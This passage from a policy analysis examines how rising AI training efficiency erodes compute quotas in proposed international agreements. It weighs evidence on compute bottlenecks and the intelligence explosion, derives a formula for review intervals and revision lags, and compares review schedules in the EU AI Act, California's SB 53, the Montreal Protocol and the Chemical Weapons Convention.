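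In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily research labour can replace computation. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, a fixed supply of computation caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

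Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible answers. When they compared labour with raw computation, σ was 2.58, so the two look like strong substitutes. As computation became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee. But their models were also growing, so an experiment close to the size of the best model became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computation, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

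The data don't support either answer over the other. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and the companies don't publish how they divide their computation, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computation for research as for training. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it makes the number of large experiments constant.

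Eth and Davidson offer several reasons to think that researchers could work around a shortage of compute. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its training computation. AI researchers with plenty of time could remove errors before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computation needed for an experiment of a given size. This last argument is weaker if developers use the same algorithms to build more capable models, because informative experiments may then have to become more demanding too.

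Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If they are right, the need to run experiments limits progress, but fairly weakly. The researchers were considering only moderate scarcity, though, so their guess is weak evidence of how fast a workforce that has grown several hundredfold would progress on the same compute budget.

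The forecasts of a large speed-up therefore depend on an open question. Davidson and Houlden set σ to exactly 1, so that scarce computation slows research but never puts a ceiling on it. A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves out the experiment bottleneck, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the bottleneck's strength among the big unsolved problems. Research could also run short of data, or of human labour for any parts that AI systems still can't do, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

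Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts it at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, below Davidson and Houlden's entire range. He argues that impressive gains on AI benchmarks translate into much smaller gains in real research, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially growing resources. Better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. Part of the gap between the estimates may arise because Naam starts from the feedback as it works today, while *r* describes research after full automation.

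Naam also wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration. That claim holds up less well, because METR has since measured a near-doubling of the pace at Anthropic. A doubling is far from an explosion, however, and doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with the sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how soon AI systems will overcome such weaknesses, which past data can't settle.

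The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, suggests in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the explosion may be the wrong frame for discussing AI safety. He has a point about quotas, because at the working rate a fixed quota loosens 81-fold in two years even without an explosion.

### What a cap does to the search for better algorithms

How much a cap slows research depends on which computation it counts. Many experiments are small training runs, so under an overall cap a developer has to divide its quota between experiments and the final model. Running AI researchers is not training, so a training quota doesn't limit it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, better chips, and more chip factories. An overall cap prevents new chips from adding to anyone's training computation, but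 developers can still use them to run more AI researchers.

A per-run cap may help the search for efficient methods. If research speed depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest model, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, freezing that size while total computation keeps growing lets developers run more such experiments every year. Cutting an overall cap, by contrast, shrinks the experiment budget and the final model together, so the number of near-full-size experiments could stay about the same. Under this assumption, a lower quota does not necessarily slow research, even if computation is the bottleneck. Parties that want a slowdown would need to limit experiments separately.

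*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on caps. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the FLOP used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under various caps.

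Two very strict caps would each have excluded only about half of the algorithmic advances studied. One limited total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, a small fraction of what the draft agreements would permit in a single run. The other limited researchers to the computing power of eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. Both caps would have allowed the transformer, whose inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips.

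The catalogue gives every innovation equal weight, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. Nine of the 36 used hardly any FLOP, because they do the same mathematics in a more convenient way and can be tested without a long training run. Some of these save time or memory but no operations, so they don't allow more work under a quota counted in operations. Barnett also counted only the experiments in the published papers. Including failed attempts and later tests at full scale would raise the totals. On the other hand, most of these researchers had no reason to save compute, and under a cap they would have found ways to test their ideas with less.

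The computation used to develop innovations has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year excluding those that used negligible FLOP. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and caps around that level could start to slow research. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run would still allow the median innovation, because its total covers many separate runs. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and would need support from other measures, including legal ones.

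By contrast, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* infers that limits on computation could substantially slow algorithmic progress. It examines how much computation developers need to benefit from a method, whereas Barnett examined how much they need to discover one. In the study's small experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of 2023, gives a factor of about 350. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore be the growing benefit of a few old ones as training runs got larger. Under limits on computation, developers would lose this growing benefit and might also overlook methods that look unpromising in small tests.

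This is only partly reassuring for the caps in the draft agreements. The lowest cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, is far above the scale at which the transformer already saves a factor of 350, so a developer within the limit gets nearly all the known gains. A method that helps only above the cap doesn't let developers do more within it. But a cap does remove the extra gain that developers used to get each year just by training larger models. The historical threefold rate includes some of that gain, so it may be too high for a period of constant or shrinking quotas.

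Davidson, who co-wrote both Forethought models, replied to this argument in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). He accepts that scale-dependent methods inflate estimates of *r*, but thinks the effect is small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The second model would have taken 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the 2025 methods, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company uses the 2026 methods to train a model with only 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching this model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain is 2.5-fold. The correction is small because companies compare models a few months or a year apart, and compute has little time to grow in between.

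A small correction can still matter near the threshold. Correcting 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers the growth rate, and therefore *r*, by about a quarter, which would bring an estimate of 1.2 below 1. However, the particular estimate of 1.2 already includes a deduction for hardware of fixed scale, so subtracting the effect again would double-count it. Davidson calls on AI companies to publish the measurements his second calculation requires. A quota body should ask for the same measurements, since they show how much compute new methods save at the scale the quota permits.

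Barnett's evidence seems more relevant to caps at the proposed levels, which leave enough compute both to discover new methods and to use them. A cap probably slows the search for better methods somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much, and it is unlikely to stop the search.

### Three paths for training efficiency

These arguments leave three broad possibilities, and a review clause has to handle whichever occurs. Under steady progress, efficiency keeps rising at about the same rate, here 9-fold a year. This would happen if better AI only compensated for ideas getting harder to find, as Naam suggests. Under a one-time speed-up, automation makes research faster until experiments or human decisions become the bottleneck, and the pace then levels off. In the example below, the pace doubles after six months, so a year brings what was previously two years of progress, an 81-fold gain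 instead of 9-fold. This is four times the historical pace, in the lower part of the range that Davidson and Houlden expect from full automation.

If acceleration continues, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. In the example, each doubling takes 10% less time, which in Davidson and Houlden's model corresponds to an *r* of about 1.3, just above their central estimate. The table shows the drift if nobody revises the quota.

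| Time since the data cut-off | Steady progress | One-time speed-up | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 months | 9 | 27 | 12 |
| 18 months | 27 | 240 | 70 |
| 24 months | 81 | 2,200 | 750 |
| 30 months | 240 | 20,000 | 31,000 |

For the first two years, the one-time speed-up loosens the quota more than continuing acceleration does, so a quota body that prepared only for continuing acceleration could miss the more urgent problem. After three years, continuing acceleration would have produced a drift of about 400 million. Such a figure is possible under Davidson and Houlden's model, since they guess that software could improve between a million-fold and 10¹⁶-fold after full automation before reaching its limits, though they describe those limits as a massive uncertainty.

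The best evidence for telling the paths apart would be a series of doubling times for training efficiency at a fixed scale. Equal times indicate steady progress, a single drop followed by equal times indicates a one-time speed-up, and times that keep falling indicate continuing acceleration. This evidence would come late, because the three columns are practically the same after six months. On the accelerating path, progress takes about 15 months to become 1.7 times as fast, which is slightly less than the speed-up METR measured, with a wide margin of error, at Anthropic. Even then, the body would need several more doublings to know whether the acceleration was continuing.

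It could learn more quickly from how companies do their research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges policymakers to gain insight into automation inside the leading companies. The most useful figure would be each company's split of compute between experiments, final training runs and running AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu had to assume. If a company keeps adding AI researchers on a fixed compute budget for experiments and its efficiency gains don't speed up, experiments are probably the bottleneck, and a one-time speed-up is more likely. If the gains keep getting faster on the same budget, labour is substituting for compute and the acceleration could continue.

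Companies could also test this by giving similar teams different amounts of computation and AI labour and comparing how much each team improves training efficiency. A few months of such trials might provide more information about σ than ten years of company accounts. However, the teams would have to work on problems of realistic size, and a company that feared a quota cut would have a motive to make its teams look slow.

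The length of training runs sets a further limit. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can run away towards infinity only if the time for one cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. If every new generation of AI researchers has to wait months for a training run, progress can be very fast, even faster than exponential, but it can't run away in this sense. Developers could shorten the runs by spending some of each efficiency gain on speed. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Inspectors who already count the FLOP of each run can easily record its duration too. They should include post-training, because developers may be able to improve a model several times through short post-training runs without repeating the long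 initial run.

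## Calculating the interval between scheduled reviews

How often a quota body has to revise a quota depends on how fast training efficiency rises, how much drift the parties tolerate and how long a revision takes. If efficiency rises at a constant rate, a short formula gives the longest workable interval between revisions. The formula also applies after a one-time speed-up, once the pace has levelled off. If progress keeps accelerating, any fixed interval eventually becomes too long.

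### The rule for a constant rate

Let *g* be the continuous growth rate of training efficiency. Over a time *t*, efficiency multiplies by e^(*gt*), where e is about 2.718. A threefold gain per year means *g* is ln 3 (the natural logarithm of 3), or about 1.1 per year. A ninefold gain per year, the working assumption that the current evidence supports, means *g* is about 2.2 per year. Let *T* be the review interval, *L* the revision lag and *D* the tolerated drift.

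Imagine that a quota body closes its data on 1 January and the resulting quota binds on 1 April, so *L* is three months. It closes the data for the next review on 1 May, so *T* is four months. With the same lag, the next quota binds on 1 August. Until that day the parties live under a quota that reflects the efficiency of 1 January, seven months earlier. Those seven months are *T* + *L*. Drift is largest at the end of them, when it reaches e^(*g*(*T* + *L*)), and it stays within the tolerance only if:

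*T* + *L* ≤ ln(*D*) / *g*

If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, the drift over seven months is a factor of 1.9, just within a tolerance of 2. If it grows ninefold a year, the drift is 3.6, which exceeds the tolerance. Counting only the four-month interval would underestimate these drifts as 1.4 and 2.1.

The table applies the rule to a tolerated drift of 2. The last two columns show the interval that remains after subtracting a lag of one or three months.

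| Pace of efficiency growth | Gain per year | Longest *T* + *L* | Longest *T* if *L* is 1 month | Longest *T* if *L* is 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 6.6 months | 4.6 months |
| Twice the historical pace | 9-fold | 3.8 months | 2.8 months | 0.8 months |
| Three times | 27-fold | 2.5 months | 1.5 months | none |
| Ten times | 59,000-fold | 23 days | none | none |

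"None" means that the lag alone uses up the tolerance. At three times the historical pace, if a body needs three months to revise a quota, drift will exceed 2 even if the body starts a new review every day. It could in principle start reviews that often, because it can close the data for one review before the previous quota takes effect, but its staff would then be working on several revisions at once.

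Errors in the yearly gain affect the interval less than one might expect, because the interval depends on the gain's logarithm. METR's two analyses of recent progress, one of Anthropic's models alone and one of all developers, imply efficiency gains of roughly 20-fold and 6-fold a year. With a tolerated drift of 2, those gains allow a *T* + *L* of 2.8 and 4.6 months, respectively. Parties who disagree about the pace of progress may still be able to agree on a review about every two months, if they keep the lag under a month.

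### Choosing the tolerated drift

A drift of 2 is only an example. The parties can judge its size by comparing it with the growth in training compute, which Heim and Koessler put at about fourfold a year since 2010, or a doubling every six months. Accepting a drift of 2 therefore allows about as much extra effective compute as half a year of growth in training runs used to add.

Raising the tolerance, *D*, increases the longest allowable *T* + *L* only slowly. Raising *D* from 2 to 4 doubles every entry in the "Longest *T* + *L*" column, but the parties would have to accept a drift of 16 to double them again. Measurement error also sets a practical minimum for *D*. If the body can measure efficiency only to within a factor of 1.5, a tolerance of 1.2 would cause it to revise quotas in response to noise.

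Parties who treat a level of effective compute as a hard ceiling should divide it by *D* to get the quota. With a ceiling of 10²⁴ and a *D* of 2, the quota would be 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and drift would bring developers up to the ceiling only on the last day before the next quota takes effect. Less frequent reviews therefore leave developers with less computation. If efficiency rises 9-fold a year and the lag is one month, a yearly review lets drift reach about 11, so the quota would have to start at an eleventh of the ceiling. With a review every 2.8 months, it could start at half the ceiling.

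Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten because developers may later find better ways to post-train a model. A quota body could also use this buffer to absorb drift. It would last 25 months at the historical pace and less than 13 months at twice that pace. But the buffer can't fully cover both. If reviews are so infrequent that drift uses it up, none will be left for improvements in post-training.

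### Schedules in existing drafts and laws

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues schedules a review conference every three years, which is far too infrequent to control drift by itself. That interval keeps drift within a factor of 2 only if efficiency grows by less than 26% a year, and any lag lowers that limit. Three years is already short for arms control, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention each hold a review conference every five years, but according to the notes to the draft, the period "may need to be further shortened".

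The draft is meant to keep growth slow by banning most research into better algorithms. It also leaves threshold changes to its technical body, which can test models whose training the parties have declared to check whether the current threshold is still low enough. But the draft sets no deadline for the body to run those tests or propose changes. A drafter borrowing from it could keep the conference for questions about the treaty as a whole and add a mandatory review of the thresholds every few months.

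An earlier draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Yearly meetings can keep drift within a factor of 2 only if efficiency less than doubles each year, again ignoring any lag.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also has a yearly schedule. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must assess by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether this definition still fits the technology. The department can recommend a new definition, but only the state legislature can adopt it. For the first report, the department accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, seven months before the deadline.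 If the rest of its evidence were equally old, *T* + *L* would be at least 19 months, even if the legislature acted on the day the report arrived. Over 19 months, drift would reach 5.7 at the historical pace and 32 at twice that pace.

The European Union's AI Act sets no interval for reviewing its compute threshold. It requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still shows the original 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act schedules other reviews, which the Commission's *Article 112* page lists. The Commission must review the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses every year, and must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. None of these provisions mentions the compute threshold, although the general report could cover it.

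The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the review dates unchanged. Under its rules, a new threshold normally takes effect only after a three-month period in which Parliament and the Council can object, and either can extend that period by another three months. The first three months alone would use up most of the 3.8 months available at twice the historical pace.

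Experience in the EU suggests that "when necessary" is a weak instruction. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold in mid-2025, to ease the burden on their own companies. Later that year, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular review periods in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series published by the Commission's own research centre. The Commission still hadn't committed to an update by the following April, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The threshold dates from 2023, so at the historical pace, efficiency had risen at least ninefold by the July 2026 text. The Commission may have had good reasons to wait, but in a quota agreement the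 same wording would let any party that gains from delay argue that a revision isn't necessary yet.

Of the schedules compared here, only Heim and Koessler's check every couple of months is frequent enough for the working assumption, and they wanted more frequent checks if efficiency gains sped up. For a drift of 2, a two-month interval leaves 5.6 months for the lag at the historical pace, 1.8 months at twice that pace and about two weeks at three times that pace. However, they were describing how often to check whether a threshold needs changing, and to satisfy the formula a quota body would also have to finish the change in the remaining time.

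| Schedule | Interval | Drift between reviews at 3-fold a year | Drift between reviews at 9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general report | 4 years | 81 | 6,600 |
| Scher and colleagues, review conference | 3 years | 27 | 730 |
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 1 year | 3 | 9 |
| SB 53 | 1 year | 3 | 9 |
| Heim and Koessler | 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The drift figures leave out the revision lag, so actual drift would be higher. The comparison is also a little unfair because the two laws don't limit anyone's training. Still, both are too slow to serve as models for a quota's review clause.

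### What a scheduled reduction does

The parties can gain time by writing the expected cuts into the agreement. If quotas fall at a continuous rate *g₀* and efficiency rises at the same rate, effective compute under the quota stays constant. If efficiency rises faster than expected, only the error, *g* − *g₀*, loosens the quota. The rule becomes:

*T* + *L* ≤ ln(*D*) / (*g* − *g₀*)

If quotas fall threefold a year while efficiency rises 9-fold, the cuts cancel half of the growth rate, which leaves growth at its historical rate. The longest *T* + *L* therefore rises from 3.8 months back to 7.6.

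| Actual efficiency gain per year | Longest *T* + *L* with no scheduled reduction | With quotas falling 3-fold a year | With quotas falling 9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | no limit | no limit, but quotas become too tight |
| 9-fold | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | no limit |
| 27-fold | 2.5 months | 3.8 months | 7.6 months |
| 59,000-fold | 23 days | 26 days | 29 days |

As the bottom row shows, a scheduled reduction helps little if the forecast is badly wrong. It helps a great deal within the range that a quota body should plan for, from 3-fold to 27-fold a year. A 9-fold yearly reduction is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale. With this reduction and a *T* + *L* of 7.6 months, the permitted effective compute would stay between half and twice the intended level anywhere in the range.

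Scheduled reductions also make frequent changes easier for developers to plan for. A large training run can take months, and its developer needs to know the limit before starting. California's law addresses a similar need by directing the Department of Technology to favour definitions that let developers work out before training whether the law covers them. Under a schedule, a developer can look up next spring's quota today, and reviewers only have to announce corrections.

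The longest *T* + *L* depends on how often quotas are cut. A 9-fold yearly reduction means a cut of 17% each month or 42% each quarter. If each cut comes at the end of its period, efficiency rises by a factor of 1.2 between monthly cuts and 1.7 between quarterly ones, which uses up part of the tolerance. With a *D* of 2 and an actual gain of 27-fold a year, monthly cuts shorten the longest *T* + *L* from 7.6 months to 5.6, and quarterly cuts shorten it to 1.6. The parties can avoid this by making each cut at the start of the period it covers, but quotas will then be slightly too low for most of that period.

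Overestimating efficiency gains makes the quotas too strict. If quotas fall 9-fold a year and efficiency rises only threefold, the permitted effective compute drops to half the intended level after 7.6 months and to a third after a year. If the parties had guessed 27-fold, it would drop to a ninth after a year. Developers could no longer train models that the parties had agreed were acceptable, including useful ones. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body exempt safe activities, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, from the training limits. Similar exemptions would reduce the effect of an overly steep schedule but not remove it. A party whose industry was shrinking because of a forecasting error would have a reasonable complaint and perhaps a reason to leave the agreement.

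An overestimate of drift is easier to undo than an underestimate, but only if no party can block the increase in quotas. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States or China could veto the reversal of an accidental cut because the cut hurt the other more. A review clause should let the quota body restore, without a new vote, any compute that scheduled cuts removed beyond the measured drift. The body should not be able to raise quotas above the effective compute that the parties originally agreed.

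Repeated cuts also make inspection harder. A per-run cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that falls 9-fold a year reaches 10²² FLOP after 25 months. Scher and colleagues chose 10²² as the level below which training needs no monitoring, and 16 H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, can complete a run of that size in about a week. The monitoring level has to fall along with the cap. If inspectors now have to watch any group of more than 16 chips, they would have to watch single chips after two and a half years at the historical pace, or after 15 months at twice that pace. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those. This is one of their main reasons for restricting research as well as computation. The problem arises with any method of making the cuts, but a schedule lets the parties know in advance roughly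 when to expect it.

### Limits that follow the largest training run

Another kind of automatic adjustment ties the limit to the largest training run. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that is always equal to the compute of the highest-compute model, or to a tenth of it. This is useful for rules that impose duties on leading developers, because it keeps the number of models that regulators must deal with roughly stable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. It also forecasts that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

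Tying a quota to the size of the largest training run adjusts it in the wrong direction. Kumar and Manning cite four- to fivefold annual growth in the computation that leading models use, so a limit set at a tenth of the largest run would rise at the same rate. With efficiency also tripling each year, the effective compute that the limit allows would grow 12- to 15-fold a year, compared with threefold under a fixed limit.

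If the limit bound everyone, it would also become circular. No party could train a model larger than the limit allowed, so the largest run to date would never change, and the limit would stay fixed while more efficient algorithms made it looser in effect. Only developers outside the agreement or in breach of it could change the limit, and by training a larger model they would raise it for everyone else. A quota should fall as measured efficiency rises, and its formula should not include the size of the largest run.

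### Whether a fixed schedule can keep pace

A fixed schedule can keep pace with any constant rate if *T* + *L* is short enough. It can also keep pace after a one-time speed-up if the parties choose the interval for the faster rate. If the gain rises from 9-fold to 81-fold a year, the longest *T* + *L* for a drift of 2 falls from 3.8 months to 1.9. Such frequent reviews would be hard on negotiators, but the interval wouldn't have to keep shrinking.

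If *g* keeps rising without limit, every fixed schedule eventually fails. A given *T* + *L* keeps drift within the tolerance only for growth rates up to ln(*D*) / (*T* + *L*). Once *g* passes that threshold, drift exceeds the tolerance before every new quota binds. Choosing a larger *D* raises the threshold but only postpones the failure. A scheduled reduction at a constant rate also only postpones it, because *g* − *g₀* still rises without limit.

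For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 7.6 months, the historical pace, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The second then takes 6.1 months, the third 4.9 and the tenth just over one. The first ten take about 34 months in total, and each one after that takes less than a month. The table shows when various fixed schedules would fail if the tolerated drift is 2.

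| *T* + *L* fixed at | First doubling that is shorter | That doubling begins after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | third | 14 months |
| 3 months | sixth | 26 months |
| 1 month | eleventh | 34 months |
| 1 week | seventeenth | 37 months |
| 1 day | twenty-sixth | just under 38 months |

Each further step toward faster reviews keeps the schedule working for less extra time. Going from six months to three adds a year. Going from a month to a week, which would be extraordinary for an international body, adds about three months, and going from a week to a day adds less than a month.

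In this example, any number of doublings would fit into 38 months. Real progress would meet limits that the formula omits, such as the time training runs take, so the last rows of the table are not a forecast. Those limits matter much less for the early rows. A *T* + *L* of six months fails after only two doublings, when efficiency has risen fourfold, and nobody has good grounds for thinking progress will stop before then.

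An agreement can improve on a fixed schedule by specifying the formula for the interval instead of a set number of months. At each review, the quota body would measure the latest doubling time and subtract the revision lag to get the next interval. With a *D* of 2 and a one-month lag, a doubling time of 3.8 months would put the next data cut-off 2.8 months after the last one. If the body then found that the doubling time had fallen to 2.5 months, the following interval would be 1.5 months.

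This method lags slightly behind acceleration because it plans each interval from the last doubling time. In the example, where each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, drift would reach about 2.5 instead of 2. The body can correct for this by subtracting 20% from the measured doubling time before it deducts the lag. But the method stops working once efficiency doubles in less time than a revision takes, because the interval can't be shorter than zero. In the example, this happens after about 26 months with a lag of three months, and after about 34 with a lag of one month. From then on, only a shorter lag helps.

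## Shortening the time from evidence to a binding quota

Frequent reviews achieve little if each revised quota takes a year to become binding. In 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, tightened one of its schedules through a procedure designed to be quick. The change still took legal force only 14 months after the US proposed it. The table uses the interval formula to compare quota bodies with lags of 14 months and one month.

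| Time between reviews | Revision lag | Largest drift at 3-fold a year | Largest drift at 9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 months | 11 | 117 |
| 1 month | 14 months | 3.9 | 16 |
| 1 day | 14 months | 3.6 | 13 |
| 12 months | 1 month | 3.3 | 11 |
| 2 months | 1 month | 1.3 | 1.7 |

A body that held one review a year and finished it in a month would control drift better than one that started a review every day but took 14 months to finish each.

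The revision lag covers several steps. The body collects and analyses data, somebody proposes a new quota, the parties decide, an official notifies them of the decision, and a waiting period passes before the change takes effect. Developers with training runs under way may then need more time to comply. Two existing treaties show how long these steps take and which ones a drafter can shorten.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

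Under the Protocol, an adjustment changes the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers, and it binds every party without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which countries have to ratify.

*Article 2*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), sets out the rules for adjustments. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. If 70 developing and 30 developed countries vote, for example, an adjustment needs 67 votes, including at least 36 from developing countries and 16 from developed ones. The adjustment takes effect six months after the official notice, unless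 the parties choose another date.

The 2007 adjustment to the Montreal Protocol brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, chemicals used in refrigeration and foam. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Montreal Protocol Amendments* page, the United States submitted its proposal, one of several, on 14 March. The parties adopted the adjustment on 21 September. The official notice, the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (2007), is dated 14 November. The adjustment entered into force on 14 May 2008, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Adjustments to Annex C of the Montreal Protocol* page. The decision therefore came 191 days after the US proposal, and the notice came 54 days after the decision. A waiting period of 182 days followed.

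Expert panels had prepared the evidence in advance. Under UNEP's text of *Article 6*, the parties must assess the treaty's controls at least every four years. They convene the panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. In 2007 the parties also had a special study, the UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Report of the Task Force on HCFC Issues* (2007), published a month before the decision. The panel favoured a faster phase-out, but its task force had not examined the cost-effectiveness of the alternatives, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). The panels' role was advisory, and the parties made the decision after a week of bargaining over money and baselines that ended on a Friday evening.

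Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol can take effect much sooner than amendments. The parties adopted both at a meeting in September 1997. The adjustments entered into force in June 1998, six months after a notice from the United Nations. The amendment entered into force 17 months later, on 10 November 1999, according to the United Nations' text of the *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997). Even in 2007, only 157 of the Protocol's 191 parties had ratified the amendment, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. If training efficiency rises 9-fold a year, 17 months of extra delay loosens a compute quota more than 20-fold.

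A quota agreement should therefore let the parties change quota levels by adjustment. It should also define training broadly from the start, because the parties might need an amendment to count a kind of computation the definition had left out.

### Technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar division. An amendment fails if a single party votes against it, and every party that voted for it must then ratify it. Technical and administrative changes to the annexes follow a simpler procedure. All changes to the annex of listed chemicals go through this simpler procedure, which avoids much of the argument over what counts as technical. A quota agreement could do the same for the annex that lists its quotas.

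Under the simpler procedure, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the organisation's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. In practice the evaluation falls within the Council's 90 days. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It normally enters into force 180 days after the parties receive notice, so an uncontested change takes about 360 days. A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the full conference.

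The parties used this procedure for additions they adopted in 2019. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives most of the dates. In April 2018 the organisation confirmed the identity of an unlisted chemical used in Salisbury, England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to the list on 16 October. The evaluation followed on 14 December and the Council's recommendation on 14 January 2019. One party then objected, and the conference did not adopt the change until 27 November. It entered into force on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

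That was 600 days after the proposal and almost 26 months after the organisation confirmed the chemical's identity. Without the objection, the change could have taken effect by October 2019, eight months sooner.

The delay left time to reach agreement. Russia had made its own proposal in November 2018, which also met an objection. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) describes consultations between Russia and the other three countries, after which Russia submitted a modified version. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) records that the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on the same day. Eight months may be a reasonable delay for consensus on a list of chemicals, but under a compute quota, with efficiency rising 9-fold a year, it would multiply the drift by 4.3.

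| Step | Montreal Protocol, 2007 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 2018 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and analysing evidence | Up to a year for a regular panel report | About six months from the chemical's identification to the proposal |
| Proposal to decision | 191 days | 407 days |
| Decision to notice | 54 days | 13 days |
| Notice to entry into force | 182 days | 180 days |
| Entry into force to compliance | About 20 months until the first cut for developed countries | No further period in the treaty |

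A treaty change that binds every state can still take effect later in some of them. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) lists the 2019 changes as in force for Canada from 5 February 2021, eight months after the date set under the treaty.

### A timetable of one to three months

If a quota body copied the durations in existing procedures, a revision would take about 15 months. Over that time, drift would be a factor of 4 at the historical pace and 16 at twice that pace. The table compares those durations with two shorter timetables, which are judgments about what governments might manage. Neither treaty has changed a limit that quickly.

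| Step | Existing procedures | Three-month timetable | One-month timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 90 days | 7 days | 3 days |
| Analysis | 60 days | 21 days | 7 days |
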